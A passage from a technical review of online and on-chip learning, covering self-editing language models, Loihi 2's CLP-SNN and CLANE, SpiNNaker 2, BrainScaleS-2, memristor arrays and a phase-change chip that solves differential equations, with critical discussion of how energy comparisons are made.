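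Smaller models in the same family could not do this. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edits. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights, and the larger one submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability emerges with scale. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from very few sessions with each small model.

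### Whether context counts as online learning

On one reading of these results, a language model already learns online as it processes context, by updating its state instead of its weights. The state changes with each token and affects later behaviour, and in delta-rule layers each change is a step of gradient descent. Written notes preserve what the model has learned. Someone who accepts this reading can agree that intelligence requires online learning and still hold that language models with fixed weights meet the requirement.

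The other reading is that context is a substitute that works for facts and instructions but fails when a model has to accumulate skills. The bank tasks fit this reading, since notes helped mainly when the same task came back. The small model that could not complete a three-step chain until it was trained fits it too. However, the methods that change weights have not accumulated much either. Compiled documents interfered with one another, and the self-editing model started again each time. In the test with three subjects, only SDFT finished at or above its starting accuracy on all of them.

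Researchers could separate the two readings by giving copies of one model the same long stream of new tasks, in which later tasks need combinations of skills from earlier ones. One copy would keep its weights fixed and write searchable notes. Another would update its weights after every task. Both would get the same feedback, storage and computing time, and would be scored on their first attempt at each task. If the copy with notes kept improving as fast as the other over thousands of tasks, there would be little reason to call context a mere substitute. If it levelled off while the other kept improving, and neither a larger store nor better search helped, then accumulating skills would seem to require changes to the weights. A third copy, retrained overnight on the day's tasks, would show whether those changes have to happen while the system is working.

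## Measurements of learning on digital neuromorphic chips

Digital neuromorphic chips can learn online, and in some tests they have used far less energy than a GPU. Most of these tests use a frozen feature extractor, so they are better evidence of how much energy learning uses than of how much a system can learn while it is running.

The most detailed measurements come from Intel Labs, which designed the Loihi 2 research chip. *Real-time Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a spiking network called CLP-SNN that learns to recognise objects from video, one frame at a time. CLP stands for "continually learning prototypes".

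### Loihi 2's learning engine

Loihi 2 has 128 cores, and each stores its neurons and their incoming connections in its own memory. The chip runs in time steps of at least 200 nanoseconds, and all cores finish one step before any starts the next. Its spikes can carry whole numbers, so a single spike can deliver a feature's value.

Each core has a circuit next to its connection memory, called the learning engine, that changes weights. For each connection, the engine can read the weight, two other stored values, two traces from the sending neuron and three from the receiving neuron. The user programs the learning rule as a sum of products of these quantities. At regular intervals, the engines on all cores apply the rule to their own connections in parallel. Conventional hardware uses much of its energy to fetch such numbers from a separate memory chip, which this chip doesn't have to do because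 they are already beside the weights.

On the first Loihi, a trace could only be a decaying record of spikes. On Loihi 2, an incoming spike's value can overwrite the sending neuron's trace, and a neuron can write its own traces directly. Learning rules can therefore use ordinary numbers without having to rely on spike timing.

CLP-SNN runs the engine once every 20 time steps, which is once per video frame. When Hajizada and colleagues ran it at every step instead, the network was 20 times slower. Their benchmark network had room for 300 prototypes with 1,280 weights each, and each frame changes at most one prototype. Although this learning is called "event-driven", the engine evaluates the rule at all 384,000 connections, because it cannot skip a connection based on what the receiving neuron did.

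### Prototypes and first spikes

A prototype is a stored example that represents a class. CLP-SNN keeps each prototype in the incoming weights of one neuron, and a class can have several. For each frame, the system does the following:

1. EfficientNet-B0, a frozen feature extractor running on an ordinary GPU, turns the frame into 1,280 numbers. The system scales these so that the vector x has length 1.
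2. Each prototype neuron multiplies x by its weights w and adds the products. The result, y, measures how similar the frame is to the prototype, with 1 for a perfect match.
3. Every prototype neuron's voltage starts at y and rises by the same amount β at each time step. The most similar prototype reaches the threshold first, fires, and resets all the others.
4. The host computer looks up the winner's label, compares it with the correct one and sends back a signal r, which is +1 if the label was right and −1 if it was wrong. For every other neuron r is 0, so their weights stay the same.
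5. If no neuron fires within 11 steps, a novelty detector fires, and an unused neuron takes the frame as a new prototype.

A neuron with similarity y fires at step (v_th − y)/β, rounded up, where v_th is the threshold. In the longer of the two main experiments, β is about 0.043 and v_th about 0.98. A neuron with a similarity of 0.9 fires at step 2, and one with 0.8 at step 5. One with 0.45 would need 13 steps, so if it were the best match, the network would treat the frame as new.

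Neural dynamics let the chip find the largest of 300 similarities without gathering them, whereas a conventional program would collect them in one place. Each neuron has access only to its own similarity, and the first neuron to spike marks the largest. This method is less precise, because similarities of 0.80 and 0.79 both produce a spike at step 5, and the host computer has to break the tie by a vote.

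### A rule that keeps weights normalised

The similarity measure works only if every prototype has length 1. After a correct prediction, the original CLP algorithm moves the winning prototype toward the frame and rescales it:

w_new = (w + αx) / ‖w + αx‖

where α is the learning rate. To calculate the length in the denominator, the system has to square and add all 1,280 new weights, and then it has to divide each weight by the result. This isn't local, because a connection has access to its own weight but not to the other 1,279. Loihi 2 would have to read the weights out of memory, calculate the length centrally and write every weight back.

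Hajizada and colleagues avoid this with an approximation. Since w and x both have length 1, the squared length of w + αx is

1 + 2αy + α²

If α is small, the square root is close to 1 + αy, and dividing by that is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − αy. Multiplying out and dropping the terms in α² gives

w_new ≈ w + α(x − yw)

Each connection now needs only its own input, its own weight and y, which the receiving neuron has already calculated. Multiplying the weight change by the feedback r makes this a three-factor rule.

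For example, let w = (1, 0), x = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.1, so that y = 0.6. Exact rescaling gives (0.997, 0.075), and the local rule gives (1, 0.08), which has length 1.003. This small error does not build up when y is positive, because each update changes the squared length by about 2αy(1 − ‖w‖²), which moves the length back towards 1. The approximation fails badly with α = 1, where the same update gives a vector of length 1.28.

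However, because of software limitations, Loihi 2 does not yet run this rule in full. It writes each prototype once and never adapts it. An unused neuron starts with zero weights, so y is 0, and with α = 1 the rule copies x into the weights. After a wrong prediction, the chip stores the frame as another prototype without changing the old one. The hardware experiments therefore test whether the chip can store examples and find the nearest one, while the adaptive rule has run only in simulation.

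In those simulations, the adaptive rule saved memory but was less accurate than copying when it used the chip's 8-bit arithmetic. At the same similarity threshold, it reached 90.1 per cent accuracy with about 1,840 prototypes, while copying reached 92.8 per cent with about 3,670. The adaptive rule lost accuracy because of rounding. A stored weight can change only in steps of 1/128, and a typical non-zero feature is about 0.04, or five steps. The learning rate falls as a prototype accumulates correct predictions, and once it reaches 0.1, a change of 0.1 times the whole feature is only about half a step.

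### Accuracy on a stream of video

Hajizada and colleagues tested the chip on 40 object categories from OpenLORIS, a collection of videos for robot vision. One "shot" is one 60-frame clip for each category, so 25 shots make a stream of 60,000 frames. The frames arrive in order and only once. The table gives accuracy after 25 shots, as well as the resources used to predict and then learn from one frame, which were measured on a shorter stream. The comparison machine is a Jetson Orin Nano, a small 15-watt computer with a GPU. Dynamic energy excludes the power a machine draws when idle.

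| Method | Machine | Accuracy | Time | Dynamic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP-SNN | Loihi 2 | 90.0% | 0.33 ms | 0.013 mJ |
| CLP | Jetson GPU | 93.0% | 1.39 ms | 1.15 mJ |
| CLP | Jetson CPU | 93.0% | 0.54 ms | 0.41 mJ |
| Replay | Jetson GPU | 90.8% | 2.41 ms | 3.11 mJ |
| Streaming discriminant analysis | Jetson GPU | 96.2% | 2.15 ms | 7.34 mJ |

Streaming discriminant analysis keeps an average for each class and a matrix that records how every feature varies with every other. The matrix lets it give less weight to differences that are common within a class. After 25 shots, CLP-SNN made about 2.6 times as many errors as streaming discriminant analysis (10.0 per cent against 3.8). A learning rule confined to one neuron cannot use such a matrix, so part of this gap may be due to local learning. With a single shot, there was too little data for the matrix to help, and CLP-SNN reached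 55.4 per cent accuracy against 54.8.

CLP-SNN doesn't forget much, partly because nothing overwrites a prototype, though a new prototype can still win frames that an older one used to classify correctly. Hajizada and colleagues describe the network as rehearsal-free, and it never trains on old examples again, but it does store them. After 25 shots, their emulation of the chip used about 1,300 prototypes, each a rounded copy of one frame's features, while the replay method had a buffer of 800 examples.

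The chip is slightly less accurate than the original CLP, mainly because Hajizada and colleagues lowered the threshold to save space. At the original threshold, copied prototypes were nearly as accurate as CLP, but the network needed about twice as many of them.

The number of inhibitory connections grows with the square of the number of prototypes, because each prototype has to be able to reset all the others. This takes 90,000 connections for 300 prototypes and 1.69 million for 1,300, slightly more than the 1.66 million connections that hold the 1,300 prototypes themselves. Intel's software also makes the learning engine visit the inhibitory connections at every update, although their weights never change.

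The resource use in the table is for the network with room for 300 prototypes, not the larger one that reached 90.0 per cent. By the paper's method of counting, a network with 1,300 prototypes would need about six times as many operations per frame. It would probably use more energy too, though Hajizada and colleagues do not report how much more.

### Which energy comparison to use

Including idle power, CLP-SNN used 0.05 mJ per frame, 341 times less than replay. That ratio reflects changes in both algorithm and hardware. The chip used 183 times less energy than CLP on the Jetson's GPU and 70 times less than CLP on its CPU. These ratios are better estimates of the hardware's contribution, but the comparison is inexact because the Jetson ran the adaptive algorithm with 32-bit numbers, while the chip copied examples with 8-bit numbers. Excluding idle power reduces these two ratios to about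 88 and 32.

The quality of the baseline can matter even more. An earlier version of the paper reported that CLP-SNN was 70 times faster than streaming discriminant analysis and used 5,600 times less energy. The baseline implementation repeatedly inverted a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix. For the October 2026 revision, Hajizada and colleagues updated the inverse directly, using a formula that Sherman and Morrison published in 1950. The new implementation is at least as accurate and needs 3.4 million multiplications per frame instead of about 2 billion. On the GPU, the time per frame fell from 23.8 to 2.15 ms and the dynamic energy from 167 to 7.3 mJ. With the chip unchanged, its speed advantage over this method fell from about 70-fold to less than sevenfold.

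The operation counts also help explain why the GPU does so badly. CLP needs only about 86,000 multiplications per frame on the Jetson and uses 1.15 mJ, or about 13,000 picojoules per multiplication. During the matrix inversion, the same GPU used about 76 picojoules per multiplication, compared with roughly 20 per operation on Loihi 2. A GPU is efficient when it does millions of similar calculations at once, but when it learns from one frame at a time, it probably uses most of its energy to start and coordinate small jobs. Online learning produces this kind of work, which is a good reason to consider different hardware for it.

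### The cost of the whole system

CLP-SNN's measurements exclude the feature extractor, the transfer of data to and from the chip, and the label comparison on the host computer. The extractor uses 24.0 mJ of dynamic energy per frame on the GPU, so a system that also learns there uses

24.0 + 1.15 = 25.15 mJ

If learning used no energy, the system would save 1.15 mJ, or about 5 per cent. If the baseline learned on the Jetson's CPU instead, the saving would be less than 2 per cent.

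Adding a Loihi 2 chip to a Jetson could increase total energy use. The published figures imply that the chip draws roughly 110 mW when idle. At 30 frames a second, this is about 3.7 mJ per frame, more than three times the energy the GPU uses for learning. If the chip stayed on all the time, it would, by these figures, save energy only above about 100 frames a second. A device that switched the chip off between frames, or gave it other work, would do better.

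A large saving therefore requires a more efficient feature extractor too. The extractor also limits what the system can learn, because CLP-SNN can only combine the features it provides. If two new objects differ only in ways the extractor ignores, adding prototypes won't separate them.

### CLANE

*CLANE*, a study from May 2026, put both the extractor and the learning layer on one Loihi 2 chip. The system, also called CLANE, recognises human actions recorded by an event camera, whose pixels report only changes in brightness. *CLANE* first trained the extractor, a spiking convolutional network, offline on 38 actions. It then froze the extractor and had the chip learn 12 new actions in sequence, using each clip once.

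The extractor occupies 76 of the chip's 128 cores. Another layer sums its spikes over the whole clip into a single vector, which must then be scaled to length 1. To do this, each neuron in the next layer squares its value and sends the square to one shared neuron, which looks up the inverse square root of the total and sends it back to all the others. The chip can do this global calculation efficiently for activity, which already travels between neurons as spikes. Normalising weights in the same way would be much harder because they stay in memory.

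The table gives accuracy on the new actions after ten clips of each, and the resources needed to process one clip. The Jetson systems used conventional networks with the same number of layers and the same write-once learning method.

| System | Accuracy | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network on Loihi 2 | 70.4% | 4.79 ms | 3.78 mJ |
| 2D network with a recurrent layer on the Jetson | 73.0% | 80 ms | 427 mJ |
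| 3D network on the Jetson | 74.9% | 9.0 ms | 2.0 mJ |

*CLANE* bases its main claim, an energy saving of more than 100-fold, on the comparison with the 2D network, which processes frames one at a time and so gives the GPU a long series of small jobs. The 3D network, which processes the whole clip at once, used about half as much energy as Loihi 2 and was more accurate.

The 3D network has to wait for a complete clip, so it is less competitive when a system must respond continuously. If a robot needed ten decisions during an action, a 3D network might have to process ten overlapping clips, using about 20 mJ in total. A spiking network could carry its state forward and avoid repeating most of the computation. *CLANE* did not test this. Its system also gave one answer at the end of each clip, and in that task the GPU used less energy.

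The learning layer again used a small share of the energy, 0.12 mJ per clip on Loihi 2, or about 3 per cent of the total. The same learning method used 11.4 mJ on the Jetson, 95 times as much.

Restricting the chip to local learning lowered accuracy more than it did in the object experiment. With the same spiking features, streaming discriminant analysis reached 85.3 per cent on the Jetson, almost 15 points more than the chip. It used 111 mJ per clip, but this implementation also inverted its matrix, so the faster formula would probably make the difference in energy much smaller.

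### Earlier learning on Loihi

The third factor of a three-factor rule was awkward to supply on the first Loihi chip. In *On-chip Few-shot Learning with Surrogate Gradient Descent on a Neuromorphic Processor*, Stewart, Orchard and colleagues (2019) wanted a separate error signal for each neuron, but the chip had only four reward variables per core. So they encoded the error in the spikes of an extra compartment of each neuron and stored it in a trace intended for another purpose. Their system learned new hand gestures in its last layer, but with five new gestures it reached only 56.2 per cent accuracy after 20 examples of each.

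In 2020 Stewart and colleagues moved the error calculation to a small conventional processor on the same chip. The processor counts each output neuron's spikes at regular intervals, compares the count with a target and triggers an update only if the difference is large. Accuracy on the same kind of task rose to 64.7 per cent after one example and 80.2 per cent after 20. A last layer trained on a GPU by backpropagation through time reached 83.5 and 91.2 per cent. Much of the remaining error therefore came from the on-chip rule and its low precision rather than from the frozen features.

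Better offline preparation later made on-chip learning much more accurate. Stewart, Neumeier and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating Brain-like Rapid Learning in Neuromorphic Edge Computing*, simulated the chip's learning rule, including its rounding, on a conventional computer. They then used backpropagation to find starting weights from which brief on-chip learning would work well. After one example of each of five new classes, the network on the chip classified 91 to 97 per cent of test examples correctly on three datasets. A simple nearest-neighbour method without such preparation classified 23 to 83 per cent correctly.

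This works well for a device that must learn a user's gestures quickly, but offline training determines what will be easy to learn. Accuracy drops drastically when the new task is unlike those used in that training, for instance when the camera image is upside down. Stewart and colleagues also say that their network will forget earlier knowledge after enough updates. CLP-SNN avoids much of this forgetting by using a new neuron for each new example. According to Hajizada and colleagues, Imam and Cleland had already used the same idea on the first Loihi to learn one odour after another.

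### Training beyond the last layer

E-prop provides an approximate learning signal for neurons in earlier layers, whose activity, unlike that of output neurons, can't be compared directly with a correct answer. The SpiNNaker 2 chip, from Dresden and Manchester, is convenient for testing e-prop. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes 152 small processors that run neuron models and learning rules as ordinary software, so researchers don't have to fit a rule to a fixed learning engine.

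In *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2*, Rostami, Vogginger and colleagues (2022) trained a spiking network from random weights on a prototype built from reprogrammable circuits. The network had 120 recurrent neurons and 25,000 weights, and training adjusted its input, recurrent and output weights. It learned to recognise spoken commands in 12 categories with 91.12 per cent accuracy. Twelve processors shared the connections, exchanged spikes every 10 ms and processed the sound in real time.

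This goes further than changing the last layer because the network had no pre-trained features, though a conventional program first converted the sound into frequency features. The 12 categories stayed the same, so the experiment did not test continual learning. The processors calculated gradients at every time step but, according to *SpiNNaker2* (2024), broadcast the error and changed the weights only at the end of each one-second recording.

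E-prop saved little memory on recordings of only 100 time steps. It needed 682 KB, and backpropagation through time would have needed 859 KB.

The energy results depend heavily on how researchers count idle power. Rostami and colleagues estimated that training on SpiNNaker 2 would take 12 times less energy than on an Nvidia V100, a large data-centre GPU. Scholze and colleagues later reported an eightfold advantage, with 52 kilojoules for SpiNNaker 2 and 419 for the V100, but training took 500 hours on SpiNNaker 2 and two on the V100. Their figure for SpiNNaker 2 includes idle power only for the part of the chip that the network used. The whole chip's baseline power is just under 250 mW, or almost 450 kilojoules over 500 hours. Counting all of it would remove most of the eightfold advantage, unless other programs used the remaining processors. Counting all the GPU's idle power would raise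 its total too, so SpiNNaker 2 might still use somewhat less energy.

Processing 1.8 million one-second recordings one at a time, in real time, takes 500 hours. This is a serious disadvantage for a developer who already has the recordings, because a GPU can process many of them at once. It is not a problem for a device that learns from sounds as they occur, because the device has to wait for the sounds anyway.

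SpiNNaker 2 can run other learning methods. *Efficient Reward-Based Structural Plasticity on a SpiNNaker 2 Prototype* (2019) used an early prototype for reinforcement learning, in which the network's actions affected what it received next. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) implemented a form of backpropagation on the chip. Designers using neuromorphic hardware therefore aren't limited to approximate local rules.

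ReckOn, a chip that Charlotte Frenkel and Giacomo Indiveri presented in 2022, is a much smaller design, with circuits that take up less than a square millimetre. It trains a recurrent spiking network with a modified form of e-prop, over periods of seconds. Frenkel and Indiveri reported training it on gesture recognition, keyword spotting and a navigation task with less than 150 microwatts. ReckOn and the SpiNNaker 2 prototype show that digital hardware can train the recurrent part of a network while data arrive. Both used small networks, and neither result shows that a deep network could keep learning on a chip for months without forgetting.

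### Comparing energy across chips

Published energy figures need checking even when they come from real hardware. The 2024 study by Stewart and colleagues reports that the first Loihi learned one sample in 10.57 ms, with a total power of 15.97 mW and an energy of 9.34 mJ. But drawing 15.97 mW for 10.57 ms uses only 0.17 mJ. The power and energy figures may cover different parts of the system or different periods, and neither can be fairly compared with a GPU's until that is clear.

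Common benchmarks can prevent some of these problems. NeuroBench, which Jason Yik and a large group of neuromorphic researchers published in 2025, has one track for algorithms and another for complete systems. The algorithm track measures memory use and counts operations and inactive neurons or connections, without requiring a particular chip. One of its tasks is to learn new spoken words from a few examples without forgetting old ones. The system track measures time and energy on actual hardware.

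Researchers need both tracks because operation counts are a poor guide to energy use. In measurements by Hajizada and colleagues, the energy per multiplication on the same GPU differed more than 100-fold between a small job and a large one. A fair energy comparison would use the best available implementation on each machine, require the same accuracy and include the feature extractor. It would also run each system at the rate at which data arrive in actual use, so that the total includes the energy used while the device is idle but has to stay on.

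These studies compare neuromorphic chips with GPUs or with the processors on a GPU board, but CLP's learning step is small enough for a much simpler machine. At one multiplication per clock cycle, a 240 MHz microcontroller like the one that learned to play Pong would need about 0.36 ms for CLP's 86,000 multiplications, nearly the same as Loihi 2's 0.33 ms. With 8-bit weights, 300 prototypes would take up 384 KB of its 512 KB of memory. Moving data would slow it down somewhat. None of these studies measured the microcontroller's energy per frame, which might be higher or lower than Loihi 2's.

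## Measurements on analog and memristor chips

In an analog chip, the physics of the circuit does the calculation, as Mead proposed. This can save a lot of time and energy, but no two analog devices are quite alike, and some keep changing after manufacture. The analog systems that have learned on their own are still small, and larger ones have mostly used weights from a conventional computer.

### Multiplying with a grid of memristors

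A memristor array is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memristor at each crossing. Each memristor stores a weight as its conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. To multiply a vector by the stored matrix, the chip applies one voltage to each row and measures the current leaving each column. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is its conductance times the voltage. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that meet in a column add up. In this example, conductances are in microsiemens (µS) and currents in microamps (µA):

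| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 V | 20 µS, so 2 µA | 40 µS, so 4 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.2 V | 60 µS, so 12 µA | 30 µS, so 6 µA |
| Current leaving the column | 14 µA | 10 µA |

A processor would need four multiplications and two additions to get 14 and 10, and it would first have to fetch the weights. A grid with a thousand rows and a thousand columns does a million multiplications at once. The chip still has to convert the input numbers to voltages and the output currents back to numbers, and the converters take up space and use energy.

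Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually store each weight as the difference between two devices' conductances. BrainScaleS-2, Heidelberg's analog chip, can also multiply matrices this way. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), the chip pairs its 512 columns to get signed weights, which leaves 256.

The grid also works in reverse. If the chip applies 0.1 V and 0.2 V to the columns, it measures 10 and 12 µA on the rows, which is the product of the transposed matrix and the voltages. Backpropagation needs this product to send errors backward, so a memristor grid doesn't need the second copy of the weights that van Gerven objects to.

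### Why learning is harder than running

Memristors are bad at making the small, controlled weight changes that learning requires. Running a trained network is easier because the chip only has to read its weights.

One problem is that a weight's upward and downward steps differ in size. Suppose a weight can range from 0 to 1, each upward pulse covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, and each downward pulse covers a tenth of the distance to 0. At 0.8, an upward pulse adds 0.02 and a downward pulse subtracts 0.08. If training applies equal numbers of upward and downward pulses, the weight should stay where it is, but it drifts toward 0.5, where the steps are equal. This drift can make the network forget something it had learned, even though the new data didn't contradict it.

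Phase-change memristors are even more lopsided. They store a weight in a tiny piece of alloy that conducts well when crystalline and badly when amorphous. Pulses that crystallise the alloy can raise its conductance gradually, but the pulse that melts it lowers the conductance abruptly. *Mixed-precision deep learning based on computational memory* (2020) measured such devices under repeated identical pulses and found that they ended up at different conductances, which then drifted and fluctuated from one reading to the next. Even a chip built only for running networks loses precision this way. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022) described one whose products were about as precise as those of a digital machine with 3- to 4-bit weights.

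Drift follows a simple formula:

G(t) = G(t₀) (t/t₀)^(−ν)

where G is the conductance, t₀ is a reference time after writing and ν is the drift exponent. In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019), an image classifier with ten classes fell to chance within about 1,000 seconds if nothing corrected for drift. The usual correction multiplies each layer's output by a single factor. This works only partly, because each device has its own ν. Take a weight of 10, stored as the difference between conductances of 40 and 30, with exponents of 0.05 and 0.03. By the time t has grown a thousandfold, the conductances are 28.3 and 24.4. Scaling both up to restore their original total gives a weight of 5.2, about half what it should be.

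Writing also wears devices out. A cell that survives ten million writes would last less than three hours if a learning rule changed it a thousand times a second.

The mixed-precision approach reduces both wear and rounding error. A conventional processor adds up the small weight changes in full precision and sends a pulse to the memristor only when the total is large enough for the device to register. If the smallest reliable step is 0.1 and each update is 0.003, the device gets one pulse for every 34 updates. The processor must store an extra digital number for each weight, which uses memory that the grid was supposed to save.

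Writing precise values to the cells is slow because the chip normally checks and corrects each one. *A Fast and Accurate Programming Strategy for Analog In-Memory Computing* reports a method that is four times faster on a chip with a 640 × 256 array, with an average multiplication error of 0.64 per cent. This is useful for installing a finished network, but helps less with a learning rule that may need to change thousands of cells after every observation.

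Another option is a learning rule that needs less precision. The review *面向物理神经网络的 BCM 规则* (黄, 黄 and colleagues) argues that device flaws and accumulated noise make ordinary backpropagation hard to apply directly to physical networks. It recommends a local rule from neuroscience that also keeps each neuron's activity stable.

### Memristor arrays that learn

A team at Tsinghua University reported a memristor chip in *Science* in 2023 that learned without checking each write. Its update scheme, STELLAR, uses the signs of the signals in the learning rule and a threshold that screens out small errors. The chip applies a standard pulse in the right direction to each cell that has to change, and it can pulse many cells in parallel. Each change is crude, but if a weight ends up too high, later errors will tend to push it back down, which doesn't happen when a finished network is installed once.

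The team tested the chip on motion control, image classification and speech recognition. According to the university, learning used about 3 per cent of the energy a specialised digital chip would need for the same tasks. This is encouraging because a specialised chip is a harder baseline than a GPU. The team focused on improving a working network by adapting it to new examples, which is also the kind of learning most likely to succeed with few writes. The memristors stored and multiplied weights but did not act as neurons with a state of their own.

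In *Learning-to-learn enables rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing* (2024), Ortner, Petschenig and colleagues reduced the number of writes further. They trained networks offline in software to find starting weights from which a network could learn a new task in a few updates, much as Stewart and colleagues did for Loihi. One of their networks classified images, and a spiking network controlled a robotic arm. The networks performed about as well on the phase-change hardware as in software.

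In 2021, Thomas Dalgaty and colleagues used the randomness of writing to memristors as part of the training algorithm. Their method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, which explores many plausible sets of weights instead of looking for a single best one. It proposes a new set of weights close to the current one, keeps it if it fits the data better, and sometimes keeps it if it fits slightly worse. A digital computer has to generate random numbers for the proposals. Memristors don't need a separate random number generator, because writing the same value twice gives two slightly different conductances.

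An array of 16,384 memristors recognised malignant tissue and abnormal heart rhythms, and the method tolerated the wear from ten million write cycles. However, the method must compare each proposed model with a stored dataset, so it is offline training that uses the chip's physics. It would need changes to learn from a stream of data.

### BrainScaleS-2

BrainScaleS-2 stores each connection's weight digitally, as a 6-bit number that doesn't drift, but its neurons are analog circuits, with each neuron's voltage held on a capacitor. The circuits run about a thousand times faster than biological neurons, so a 20 ms time constant becomes 20 microseconds. The present chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 connections (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025, *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*).

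The chip also contains two small processors that apply the learning rules. *Integrating programmable plasticity in experiment descriptions for analog neuromorphic hardware* (Spilger, 2024) calls this "hybrid" plasticity. While the analog network runs, an ordinary program reads measurements from it and calculates whether to change a weight and by how much. Researchers can therefore try new rules without building a new chip. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024), for example, deals with plasticity on several timescales.

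The clearest demonstration of learning is several years old. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2018), in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, used a prototype with 32 neurons and 1,024 connections to learn a simplified version of Pong. The chip simulated the game as well as the player. Each round went as follows:

1. The ball was in one of 32 columns, and the input for that column sent a burst of spikes to all 32 neurons.
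2. The neuron that fired most often won, and the paddle moved toward that neuron's column.
3. The processor calculated a reward R, which was 1 for the right column, 0.7, 0.4 or 0.1 for a column one, two or three places away, and 0 otherwise.
4. It then changed each weight by

   Δw = β (R − R̄) A

   where β is the learning rate, R̄ is the recent average reward for that ball position and A is an eligibility trace.

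The last of these is a three-factor rule. An analog sensor at each connection measured the trace while the network ran, so the processor only had to read it. After 50,000 rounds, which took 25 seconds, the network aimed well enough to catch the ball from about 93 per cent of columns.

#### Noise and calibration

The chip needed its own noise to learn. In an ideal simulation without noise, the network gave nearly the same answer every time the ball was in a given column. The reward then equalled its average, so R − R̄ was zero and the weights stopped changing. Performance never rose above chance. On the chip, random fluctuations sometimes made a different neuron win, and if that earned more reward, the rule strengthened that neuron's connection. When Wunderlich and colleagues added artificial noise to the simulation, it learned faster and somewhat better than the chip, so a digital machine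 can also supply the noise.

Learning also corrected for differences between neurons. Wunderlich and colleagues froze a set of learned weights that let the network catch the ball from 85 per cent of columns. They then shuffled which physical neuron represented which paddle position. With the same weights, the figure fell to 47 per cent, because the weights had adapted to the individual characteristics of particular neurons. Another 50,000 rounds of learning raised it to 81 per cent.

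The flaws of analog hardware are a strong practical argument for on-chip learning. Without it, engineers have to measure and adjust every neuron on every chip, and weights trained for one chip may not suit another. Mead's silicon retina also used learning to correct for such flaws. The argument doesn't extend to digital chips that compute identical neurons, because they don't have these flaws.

The game's ideal solution is a fixed table that maps each of the 32 columns to its own neuron, so learning could stop once the network had learned it. The game was much easier than the version of Pong described earlier, which the microcontroller learned from the screen image.

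#### Speed and energy

Wunderlich and colleagues compared the chip with a simulation on one core of a desktop processor, which took 40 minutes for the same 50,000 rounds, almost a hundred times as long as the chip. But an unoptimised Python script that calculated the weight changes took up most of that time. Simulating the network itself, with noise, took 4.3 ms per round, about 20 times the 0.22 ms it took on the chip. They claim only that the chip was at least ten times faster, which is fair.

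The chip drew 57 milliwatts and used about 23 microjoules per round. The desktop processor used 106 millijoules, about 4,600 times as much, just to simulate the network. But a desktop processor is a poor choice for simulating 32 neurons. If a 240 MHz microcontroller drew 100 milliwatts and spent 20 clock cycles on each neuron for every 0.1 ms step of simulated time, it would simulate each round's 200 ms of activity in about 5 ms. That would use about 0.5 millijoules, some 23 times as much as the chip.

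Running a thousand times faster than biology is ideal for experiments in which the chip also simulates the environment, because months of biological learning take about an hour. The speed is awkward for a robot in the real world, where events happen at normal speed.

### Larger analog systems

A digital core can use the same circuit to calculate a thousand neurons one after another, but each analog neuron needs its own circuit for as long as the network runs, so a larger network needs more silicon. Researchers at Heidelberg are therefore linking many chips. Ilmberger and Schemmel designed a rack unit for 24 chips, with about 12,000 neurons and 3 million connections, and expect the approach to reach at least 120 chips, with 61,000 neurons and 15 million connections. In their measurements on a four-chip prototype, a spike took between 0.9 and 1.3 microseconds to travel from one chip to another.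 This is equivalent to about a millisecond of biological time, a delay that most networks should tolerate.

These measurements covered communication, and the prototype did not perform a learning task. The system is also inefficient. Its control boards use more than ten times as much power as the neuromorphic chips, and the 24 boards of a full unit need about 400 watts. Ilmberger and Schemmel acknowledge this and treat the system as a research platform. *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) proposes connecting the chips more directly, as small dies in a shared package, and tests the design in simulation.

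Most networks for such hardware still learn offline. Pagkalos and Poirazi (2026), in *Decoupling the clocks of learning and computing in spiking neural networks*, point out that the fine time steps needed to resemble a continuous circuit make backpropagation through time more computationally demanding and less stable. Their method, ChronoProp, simulates the network in fine steps but calculates gradients only from each neuron's spike count in 10 ms bins. It estimates how the count depends on the input by fitting a simple curve to measurements of the neuron at many steady currents.

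With steps of 0.1 ms, recurrent networks trained with ChronoProp recognised 80.1 per cent of spoken digits and 65.0 per cent of spoken commands, compared with 63.6 and 26.4 per cent for the same networks trained by backpropagation through time. With steps of 1 ms, backpropagation through time usually did as well or better. The ChronoProp networks also tolerated simulated hardware defects better. These results all come from software, so the method's performance on a real analog chip is still unknown, but it could make offline training more competitive with learning on the chip.

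### The phase-change chip for neural dynamical systems

A chip announced in July 2026 does part of its calculation using drift in phase-change memory, which most designers try to suppress. A team led by Yang Yuchao published the work in *Science* as "A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors", according to Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026).

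A neural dynamical system here is a differential equation dx/dt = f(x), where f is a small neural network. To solve it, a computer moves x forward in steps of length Δt. The chip uses a standard method that evaluates f four times per step, multiplies the results by Δt and combines them. Choosing Δt is difficult, so the solver estimates the error of each step and tries again with a smaller step if the error exceeds a tolerance. With this method, the error in one step is roughly proportional to the fifth power of Δt. If a step of 0.1 gives an error of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the tolerance is 10⁻⁷, halving the step divides the error by about 32, which is just enough. A conventional chip has to read data, multiply, compare and write results for every attempt.

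Maier (2026), in *Turning a Flaw into Feature*, explains how the new chip shortens this search:

1. A pair of pulses sets a phase-change cell to a conductance that stands for a candidate value of Δt.
2. The conductance drifts along a curve that the team has measured in advance, which changes the candidate without any further writing.
3. Meanwhile, a second array holds the weights of f and does the matrix multiplications.
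4. If the estimated error is still too large, the chip pulses the cell again to get a smaller step. Otherwise it moves on.

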